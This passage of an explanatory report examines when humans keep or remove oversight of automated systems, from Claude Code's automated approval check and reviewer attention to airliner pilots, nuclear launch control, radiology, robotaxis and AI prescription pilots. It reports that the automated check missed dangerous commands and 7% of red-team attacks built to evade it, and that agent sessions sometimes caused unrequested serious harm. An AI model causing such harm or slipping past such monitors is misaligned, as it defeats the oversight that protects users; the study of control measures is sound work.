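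Many users had already stopped reviewing commands one by one. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These users chose to give the agent more autonomy, as experienced users did when they auto-approved more often. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether, so for engineers like these, the automated check increases supervision.

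### What an inattentive reviewer is worth

In the refund example, a $5 review caught half of all $1,000 errors, which gave a break-even error rate of 1%. That break-even rate rises if the reviewer catches fewer errors.

| Share of errors caught | Average saving per review if the agent errs 3% of the time | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15.00 | 1% |
| 17% | $5.10 | 2.9% |
| 13.6% | $4.08 | 3.7% |
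| 5% | $1.50 | 10% |

If the agent errs 3% of the time and the clerk does only as well as Anthropic's testers, the company loses 92 cents per review and would do better to stop reviewing, even though the agent hasn't improved.

A more reliable agent makes fewer errors, but it can also make reviewers less attentive, which raises the break-even error rate below which review isn't worth its cost. Suppose an upgrade cuts errors from 3% to 2%, and the break-even rate is 1%. If clerks stayed as attentive as before, the company would keep review until errors fell below 1%. But if seeing fewer errors lowers their catch rate to 13.6%, the break-even rate rises to 3.7% and the company drops review while the agent still makes errors 2% of the time.

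This calculation assumes that a careless review costs as much as a careful one, which is often false. If a clerk spends two seconds on a review, the labour costs a few cents, and even a 13.6% chance of catching a $1,000 error is worth having. The wait is still expensive, because the agent may stand idle for ten minutes until the clerk looks at the screen. The calculation therefore supports dropping review mainly where work stops until someone approves it.

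At a 3% error rate, closer attention that raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 50% saves an extra $10.92 per refund. A company that sees its reviewers missing errors could spend up to that much per refund on better review instead of giving up on it.

When errors are cheap, an automated check greatly weakens the case for a human reviewer. In Anthropic's study, the check missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers caught only six of those, or about 0.6% of all dangerous commands. If the same held for refunds, the break-even error rate would be 88%, and hardly any agent is wrong that often. For a $10 million error, the break-even rate would still be below one in 11,000. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

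### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. Large organisations have had more time to decide, and anyone can switch back to approving actions themselves.

For people who never chose a setting, this change moves the agent from about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale to about level 7, so it no longer waits for their approval. Few changes described so far have affected so many users at once. Anthropic justified it largely by how badly people review, not by claiming that the coding model had become safe enough to run unsupervised.

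Capability still matters, because the check itself relies on AI models. As these models improve, developers can build better reviewers as well as better agents, which gives them a reason to replace the human reviewer even when the agent's error rate stays the same. But an agent and a check built on similar models may share blind spots. Even after Anthropic had strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had designed to get past it. Ordinary work contains far fewer attacks than this test did, so 7% isn't the share of dangerous actions that the check would miss in practice.

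Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than its experimental evidence. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, perhaps using manual approval for riskier jobs, and a model graded the harm. The company also says that teams using the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests, but that could equally be because busier teams adopted it sooner.

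The experiment compared the automated check with a person who sees every prompt, and it showed that people review badly when an agent asks them constantly. Anthropic reported no results for people who saw only a handful of risky prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that people are useless as reviewers in general.

### Keeping people attentive

The easiest remedy is to ask people less often. Suppose a programmer gets 400 prompts a day, of which ten could do lasting damage. A programmer who saw only those ten could spend two minutes on each and finish in twenty minutes. The higher rejection rate for plans offers some support for this, as does the finding that people monitor well when nothing else competes for their attention. But deciding which ten to show is difficult. The software that sorts the prompts also determines which ones no person sees, so its mistakes matter as much as the programmer's.

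A company can also plant false commands, as Anthropic's vendor did, to find out how many its reviewers catch. If it planted 100 and the reviewers refused 14, their true catch rate would probably be between 8% and 22%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the company shouldn't rely on its reviewers, and it is far more informative than a record of who pressed the approval key.

It is less clear whether planted commands would make people more attentive. Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. A planted command that never runs may avoid this, as long as the reviewer learns afterwards that it was a test. But extra errors alone may not help, since people in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues did better only when the routine's reliability kept changing. Planting commands in irregular bursts may therefore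 work better than planting them at a steady rate, though nobody seems to have tried this with AI agents.

To keep operators from losing their skills, Bainbridge suggests that they run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if managers dismiss that idea, train on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies more than fixed responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

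There is little direct evidence that lack of practice weakens supervision. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between automated and manual control every ten minutes and found no lasting loss when people returned to manual control. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget much, so the result shows only that frequent switching does little harm.

The payments company could have its two remaining clerks decide refunds unaided for one day a month and compare their decisions with the agent's. At $60,000 a year each, that would cost around $6,000 a year in wages. The practice would keep both clerks able to judge refunds, but they couldn't keep up with all the requests if the agent failed.

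## Where has autonomy stayed capped despite better machines?

For years, people have kept certain decisions about airliners, nuclear weapons and medical scans for themselves, even as the machines improved. These caps on autonomy are the best evidence that it doesn't have to rise with capability. They have held for quite different reasons, and the cap on medical scans looks the weakest.

### Airliners

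An autopilot flies most of a typical airline flight, and it can also land the aircraft at airports with the right equipment. FLYER magazine has pictured an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots held their hands just above the controls.

European rules still require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airbus and Dassault approached the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, in 2017 about flying with one pilot, according to the Bosnian article *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* (Forbes BiH). Airbus expected to have the technology ready in some aircraft by 2025. It also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on long-haul flights that would have only one pilot in the cockpit most of the time.

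EASA looked at two proposals. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Under "single-pilot operations", one pilot would fly the whole way alone. In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that even the first proposal was as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

The detailed findings come from a study that EASA commissioned from the Dutch and German aerospace centres. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, draw on interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They found four main problems with leaving one pilot alone:

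- **Illness.** A pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, according to one simulation study. Sensors that track the eyes or heart are less accurate, especially when someone is only partly impaired. Software that looks for illogical inputs would be slow to notice during a cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time.
- **Mistakes.** In one simulator scenario, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. Nobody corrected it until the second pilot came back and they worked through the decision together.
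- **Waking up.** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The procedure in the experiments kept the woken pilot out of all decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this hard to follow.
- **Toilet breaks.** The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average.

None of this shows that flying with one pilot would be less safe. The researchers couldn't judge how well several planned systems would work because manufacturers hadn't given them the details. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

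Autonomy in airliners has stayed capped largely because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to remove a pilot. EASA now wants to see the benefits of new cockpit technology proven on two-pilot flights before it considers allowing fewer pilots. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but it may also make the cap harder to lift, because if the technology makes two-pilot flights safer, passengers and regulators may not want to give up that gain to save a pilot's salary.

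The savings are also limited. Rutten and colleagues found that letting one pilot sleep would leave most costs unchanged unless regulators also let crews work longer, and they saw no sign of that. Supporters quoted by Forbes BiH, however, expect airlines to spend less on pay and training. If a second pilot cost $300 an hour on a flight with 200 passengers, removing that pilot altogether would save $1.50 per passenger per hour.

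Pilots' unions oppose single-pilot flying over safety and presumably jobs. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reports that EASA paused its efforts after strong opposition from unions such as the Air Line Pilots Association. EASA gives only safety reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the unions influenced the decision. The pilots' federation IFALPA said the study had validated its concerns but was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

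In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration tightened a related cap by ending exemptions that had let single pilots fly some Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations that meet the rules for smaller aircraft. But single pilots were flying both groups, so the comparison doesn't show how much safety a second pilot adds. The agency also found that people had broken the conditions of the exemptions, in some cases by falsifying records.

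More AI is coming to European cockpits. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the EU's aviation regulator is moving towards specific AI requirements for different areas of aviation. AI can therefore take on a growing share of the work while both pilots remain in the cockpit.

### Nuclear weapons

No nuclear-armed state is known to have left the decision to launch its missiles entirely to a machine, though such a machine wouldn't need advanced AI. By 1985, Soviet engineers had built much of a system that would launch missiles when its sensors reported an attack.

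In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still let AI interpret radar signals, choose targets or recommend a strike.

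Later commitments have been broader but vaguer. President Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Involvement is a weaker condition than control, since an officer who only passes on a computer's order is still involved.

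Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. It reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought but didn't mention AI (Newsbomb, *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»*, 2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

The United States and China have both avoided wider agreements. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed 20 non-binding principles on military AI, but neither of them did. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" over such limits, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The Russian site Pravda.Ru, in *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, says no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN resolution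 calling for human control of nuclear command systems.

### Can anyone check a promise about software?

Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a program inside a bunker advises an officer or gives the order. A government that let foreign inspectors read its launch software would reveal secrets an enemy could use, and it could install different software after the inspectors left. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding.

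Even promises to limit weapons that inspectors can count are fragile. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the two countries and China could voluntarily limit their missiles and bombers, but warns that such a deal could become unstable without formal verification.

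This cap probably survives because governments want to keep it anyway. A leader gains little by giving a machine the power to start a nuclear war, and a false alarm could destroy the leader's own country. Speed also matters less than it does for a ship's guns if some weapons would survive a first strike. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can check the warning and still retaliate hours later.

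On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and waited for other evidence, which never came. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm. One case can't show how reliably people catch such errors, but a single correct refusal to act on a false alarm like this could be worth more than the entire cost of staffing the post.

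### The Soviet exception

The Soviet Union worried that an American strike could kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Its answer was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described it as a series of conditions:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. It looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, using seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors.
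3. If it finds them, it checks whether it can still communicate with the military's General Staff. If it can, and there are no signs of further attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the line is dead, it gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.

Those officers could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast orders to the remaining missiles. Accounts differ on whether the system could also launch without the officers, and more recent ones suggest it couldn't. Several former officials said Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

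Perimeter is only a partial exception because a person probably still makes the last decision. But the machine determines who that person is, and the officers would have to rely on it to detect that their superiors were dead. The leader also makes the most important choice, whether to switch the system on, before anyone knows whether an attack is real.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if everyone in the Kremlin dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Granting a machine some autonomy can therefore give a person more time to decide. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that Russia was said to be still improving the system, and expresses doubt that its safeguards are as good as the government believes.

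American use of AI in nuclear operations seems modest. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear use is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, though work continues on protecting nuclear communications from hackers. The former officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* worry more about AI in early-warning systems, where it could shape what a president believes without making the decision.

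### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all the medical AI devices it had cleared, according to a 2025 essay by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Yet American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015, which made radiology the country's second-best-paid medical specialty.

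Most radiology AI tools flag a suspected problem, measure something or move urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist still signs the report. These limits on what the tools are allowed to do are better evidence of low autonomy than radiologists' high employment. Employment could stay high even if AI read the easy scans alone, because hospitals could hire more radiologists for difficult scans and cheaper reading could lead doctors to order more scans.

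A few AI systems can report on X-rays without a radiologist, but only in the easiest cases. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which can issue reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, Plesner and colleagues (2023) found that it could have correctly cleared 120 of them (7.8%) on its own. It would also have cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a much lower share than the original radiologists' reports had missed.

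Breast screening has begun to move from two human readers toward one, a reduction EASA hasn't yet accepted for airliner pilots. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) had AI estimate each woman's risk. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but generally only the highest-risk ones went to a second reader. This cut the number of readings by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found.

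Several constraints keep that last reader in place. Regulators authorise most tools only as aids. American law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. Mousa also reports that insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

Performance is also part of the reason. Models that beat radiologists on test images often do worse in hospitals with different scanners and patients, and many look for only a few conditions. Reading images took up just 36% of radiologists' time in one study cited by Mousa. Most of the job would remain even if a model did all of that reading, but a hospital could then give the reading to the model and keep doctors only for the rest.

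### How many trials are enough?

A machine may have no recorded failures only because it hasn't run for long. If it fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−np), which falls to about 5% when np is 3. So showing that the failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/p failure-free trials. This is the rule of thumb from the refund example, which statisticians call the rule of three.

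Suppose a hospital wants to show that a model wrongly clears fewer than one in 1,000 scans that contain a cancer. It needs to test the model on 3,000 scans with cancer and find no misses. If one scan in 200 contains a cancer, it must collect about 600,000 scans to get them. A hospital that takes 300 a day would need five and a half years, although twenty such hospitals together could do it in a little over three months.

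Regulators commonly want catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly that many hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Engineers can shorten this testing by using backups. If two systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each system to the 32,000-hour level takes under 100,000 hours. But two AI models trained on similar data may fail in the same unusual storm, and showing that they don't would require testing them in very many unusual storms.

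Nobody has a good test for a nuclear launch system. Forty years without a false launch would show only that the system's yearly failure rate was probably below 7.5%. Simulated crises could supply more trials, but nobody knows how closely they resemble a real crisis.

Each substantial upgrade also weakens the evidence gathered on earlier versions. An airline with a billion safe hours on last year's model can't simply count them toward this year's, even if the new one is better on every benchmark. Rapid improvement can therefore prolong a cap on autonomy, because the machine keeps changing before anyone has finished testing it.

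### What keeps the caps in place

| | Airliners | Nuclear weapons | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | Hundreds of lives in one crash | Millions of lives or more | Usually one patient per error, but a shared fault could harm many |
| Proving reliability | Very slow for rare failures | Practically impossible | Feasible for common conditions, slow for rare ones |
| Licensing | Two pilots required on commercial jets | No outside licence; each state sets its own rules | Regulators authorise tools; doctors need licences |
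| Liability | Airline and manufacturer can face lawsuits | No court could make good the loss | Doctors and hospitals can face lawsuits; insurers are wary of software acting alone |
| Organised labour | Strong unions, openly opposed | No comparable role | Professional bodies with some influence |
| Cost of the human | Small per passenger | Trivial beside the weapons | Large: about $520,000 a year on average in the US |

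No single row explains all the caps. Unions can't explain why humans still control nuclear weapons, and the size of the worst loss can't explain why radiologists still sign routine reports. For both nuclear weapons and airliners, the possible loss is so large that the break-even error rate is tiny, and employing a human costs little compared with what that person protects.

Radiology has neither advantage. If a radiologist who earns $520,000 reads 13,000 scans a year, each reading costs $40, which gives a hospital a strong reason to automate the simple ones. The cap on autonomy in radiology depends more on laws, insurers and the weaknesses of current models, all of which can change within a few years. If autonomy tends to rise with capability, it should rise next in radiology, and ChestLink suggests that it has started to.

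### Exceptions or limits?

These fields show that capability alone does not bring autonomy. They are also evidence against the claim that autonomy keeps spreading to higher-stakes uses, since two of the caps hold where mistakes would be worst. They are weaker evidence against the general tendency for autonomy to rise with capability, because they were selected as examples of caps that held. A fair test would choose fields without knowing the outcome and include those that have since lost their caps.

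Machines have also taken over more of the work under each cap. An airliner's crew in the 1950s could include a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, jobs that have since disappeared. AI now sorts the scans that radiologists read. People have kept the last step, or the job of stepping in when something goes wrong.

Most uses of AI agents have little of this protection. The payments company needs no licence to let an agent issue refunds, no union is fighting to keep the approval prompt, and 3,000 test refunds cost little. Changes to its payment code are closer to the aviation case, but a regulator will make the company prove the agent's reliability first only if the law in its country covers such software.

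### Does the person still decide?

A formal cap on autonomy has little effect if the person always follows the machine. Pilots still decide some things, such as where to divert, and the simulator error shows that a second opinion can matter. For most of a cruise, though, they monitor an autopilot and rarely have to intervene, which is the situation most likely to produce complacency.

Radiologists seem to keep more real control. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so they were not simply signing off on its output. That could change as they get used to better tools. A hospital can test whether it has by planting wrong AI readings and checking whether radiologists catch them, much as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands.

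Nobody can run that test on a president. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning can't examine the satellite data and must rely on officers, who rely on software. If an AI system reports a 98% chance that an attack is real, the president is still free to wait, as Petrov did. But Petrov could look for confirmation from other sources. If the AI system had already combined those sources into its 98%, the president would have no independent source left to check.

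## What has led caps to be removed?

Lifts, metro trains and taxis once needed a human operator, and only a clinician could make a diagnosis or renew a prescription. Machines now do some of this work alone. People allowed this from about two to about fifty years after the machines became able to do it, though both dates are often debatable.

### Lifts

Lifts that needed no operator existed by 1900, but people who entered one tended to walk straight out and ask where the operator was, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015). Many large buildings kept their operators for another fifty years.

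Distrust explains only part of this delay. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* notes that operators still performed essential tasks as lifts became more automated. A push-button lift could serve a small block of flats, but in a skyscraper during the morning rush, someone had to decide which of a dozen lifts should answer each call. Equipment that could coordinate them came into use only around 1950, so for the largest buildings the delay may have been just a few years.

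A strike by New York's lift operators in September 1945 kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, according to WLRN (2015), and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. Building owners learned that an operator could cost them far more than a wage. Manufacturers then worked on lifts with an emergency stop button, a telephone and an automated voice, according to the blog post *The Strike That Automated Passenger Lifts*. These features replaced the reassurance that operators had given, which passengers had missed in 1900.

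The strike probably sped up the change more than it caused it, since better equipment arrived at about the same time. Operators' jobs also took years to disappear. Their union counted 35,000 operators in New York in 1950 and still counted 10,000 in 1963.

### Metro trains

Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but an operator in the cab still closes the doors and starts the train. Lille opened a metro with no staff on its trains in 1983.

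Unattended lines made up only 9% of the world's metro length in 2023, or 1,686 km, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. The operator RATP Dev now puts the total at over 2,300 km (Railway Pro's *Study*). Cities have automated mainly new lines, because converting an old one means replacing signals and often adding platform doors while passengers are still using the line.

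Metros were easier to automate than other railways because they don't share their tracks with other traffic. UITP (2025), the international public transport association, includes an exclusive right-of-way in its definition of a metro. Where no road crosses the line and doors separate passengers from the track, the system mostly has to locate its own trains and rarely has to recognise people, animals or vehicles in their way.

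Main-line trains meet all of these, and they need more room to stop. A train that brakes at one metre per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop from 60 km/h but almost a kilometre from 160 km/h. A human driver often couldn't stop in time either, but can inspect the damage and help passengers stranded far from a station. Europe's Rail's *From Urban Rail Perspective* (2026) sets 2030 as the target for unattended operation.

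Driverless trains may not need a fenced track. The mining company Rio Tinto has run ore trains without drivers in Western Australia since 2018, on long lines with level crossings. But few people live near the track, and the trains carry no passengers.

### Driverless taxis

In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a car built by Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. Waymo began testing without anyone in the driver's seat near Phoenix in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. It had chosen an area with wide roads and little rain and mapped it in detail, which made driving conditions more predictable and so closer to those on a metro's closed track.

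Waymo opened its service before proving that its cars would kill fewer people than human drivers. Around that time, it published a record of 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and 65,000 without. American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles, so by the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars had a lower death rate.

Better evidence came later, when Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, and such comparisons depend on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported, but the differences are too large for modest errors to reverse. The results helped to justify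 expanding the service, but they came too late to explain why Arizona allowed it in 2020.

Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which would be much more expensive if Waymo had to pay a driver for each car.

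### Diagnosis and prescriptions

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could diagnose a disease without a clinician interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. The authorisation came about two years after Google researchers reported, in 2016, software that matched eye doctors on stored images.

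Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the device on 819 patients. It caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Regulators accepted a machine that missed about one case in eight, partly because many people with diabetes weren't getting their eyes examined at all. A patient's next test could also catch disease that the device had missed.

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions. The state can temporarily waive some of its rules for companies that test AI, and in October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal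 after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

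After seven months the trial was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's own doctors had agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, and thought it overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, but the state has begun an independent evaluation. By November the state had kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

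Utah has since gone further by letting the company Nolla Health offer AI-written prescriptions for acne creams, including first prescriptions, from 5 October. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. To move past this stage, Nolla must match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a patient who shouldn't get the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

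That standard may be weaker than it sounds, because 100 patients may include few hard stops. If there are ten, a system that misses one hard stop in ten on average would still have a 35% chance of catching them all. Doctronic's larger sample is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of its first 1,250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.24%. That is probably acceptable for acne cream, but much less so for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list.

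### What the cases have in common

All of these machines work in a bounded setting, such as a lift shaft, a closed track, a mapped city or a short list of drugs. This seems to be the most important condition, because it makes the others easier to meet. When fewer kinds of things can go wrong, a safety record builds up faster and an insurer can price the risk.

In each case the human was also expensive or scarce. Lift operators could shut down a city by striking, and a taxi driver's pay is a large part of the fare. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A second airline pilot, by contrast, costs each passenger very little.

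Someone usually accepts liability too. A metro operator or Waymo runs its own vehicles, so it can't easily blame a driver. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. But Stanford law professor Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if errors injure patients (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The state later told the medical board that updated terms clarified liability.

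A measurable safety record matters less at the start than one might expect. Regulators seem to want enough evidence to begin and a way to keep collecting it. When Waymo opened, for example, it had data on minor crashes but hardly any on deaths.

These conditions come from cases where people did remove the human, so they may look more decisive than they are. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, met them about as well as Waymo did and still lost its permission.

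On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise staff hadn't mentioned the dragging when they met officials the day after the crash.

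Waymo kept its permits because regulators had lost trust in what Cruise told them, not in the technology itself. A safety record is only useful if the people who rely on it hear about the failures, and Cruise's silence about the worst part of the crash gave regulators reason to doubt the rest of its record. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Suspending Cruise also caused the public little disruption, because few people depended on its cars and San Francisco still had human taxi drivers. Waymo now provides about 51,000 rides a day in California. If its cars eventually replaced most taxi drivers, a regulator would find it much harder to suspend the service.

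### Are the delays getting shorter?

| | Machine could do the job | People let it work alone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | 1900 | 1950s, in most large buildings | about 50 years |
| Metro trains | 1968 | 1983, in Lille | 15 years |
| Taxis | 2015 | 2020, near Phoenix | 5 years |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2016 | 2018 | 2 years |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | about 2025, by the company's account | not after seven months of the trial | unknown |

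The table is weak evidence that people now hand over control faster. The delays seem to shrink steadily, but other reasonable dates would change them a lot. The longest delay, for lifts, nearly disappears if we count from when equipment could manage a whole skyscraper, and the delay for metros hasn't ended yet if we count until most lines run unattended.

The choice of cases also favours short delays among recent technologies, because the table includes only those whose caps have been removed. A machine that became good enough in 2016 can appear in the table by 2026 only if its delay was at most ten years, so machines with longer delays are missing. The radiology models whose reports doctors still sign may be among them.

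### Software agents

Most software agents need no licence, so an owner can remove a cap just by changing a setting. Public distrust is also less likely to delay this. Lifts didn't need a licence like a doctor's or pilot's either, but they kept their operators partly because passengers could see when nobody was driving, and distrusted those lifts. A customer whose refund an agent has refused may never learn that no person reviewed the claim.

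Agents also tend to meet the four conditions less well than the machines that gained permission. An agent that issues refunds of up to $200 works in a bounded setting, but one with a web browser and a company's passwords does not. Its owner can measure common errors quickly but can hardly measure rare disasters. It may also be unclear whether the owner or the model's developer would pay for a disaster.

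The payments company could copy Utah's stages. A clerk would approve the first 250 refunds in advance and check the next 1,000 afterwards, then review a sample. But at 2,000 refunds a day, the agent would finish both stages on its first day. Fraud that takes three months to surface wouldn't show up during either stage, so the company would need to set a minimum time for each stage as well as a number of cases. A new model released in the meantime might have to start again from the first stage.

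Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report its results monthly and lets the state end the trial at any time. Unless the payments company gives someone similar powers, the managers who save money by using the agent will also judge whether it has passed.

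## Do developers restrict models that become more dangerous?

Developers do restrict models that become more dangerous, at least for a while. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took internet access or tools away from some of their most capable models, and OpenAI decided not to release one model. These restrictions are the best recent evidence against the claim that better models get more autonomy. But most of the pauses lasted only weeks, and the models then went back to working alone under closer automated monitoring.

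### How a threshold triggers restrictions

Many AI developers have published frameworks that set out what they will do if a model becomes able to cause severe harm. The frameworks define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the frameworks commonly include a commitment to halt development if those safeguards aren't ready.

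OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

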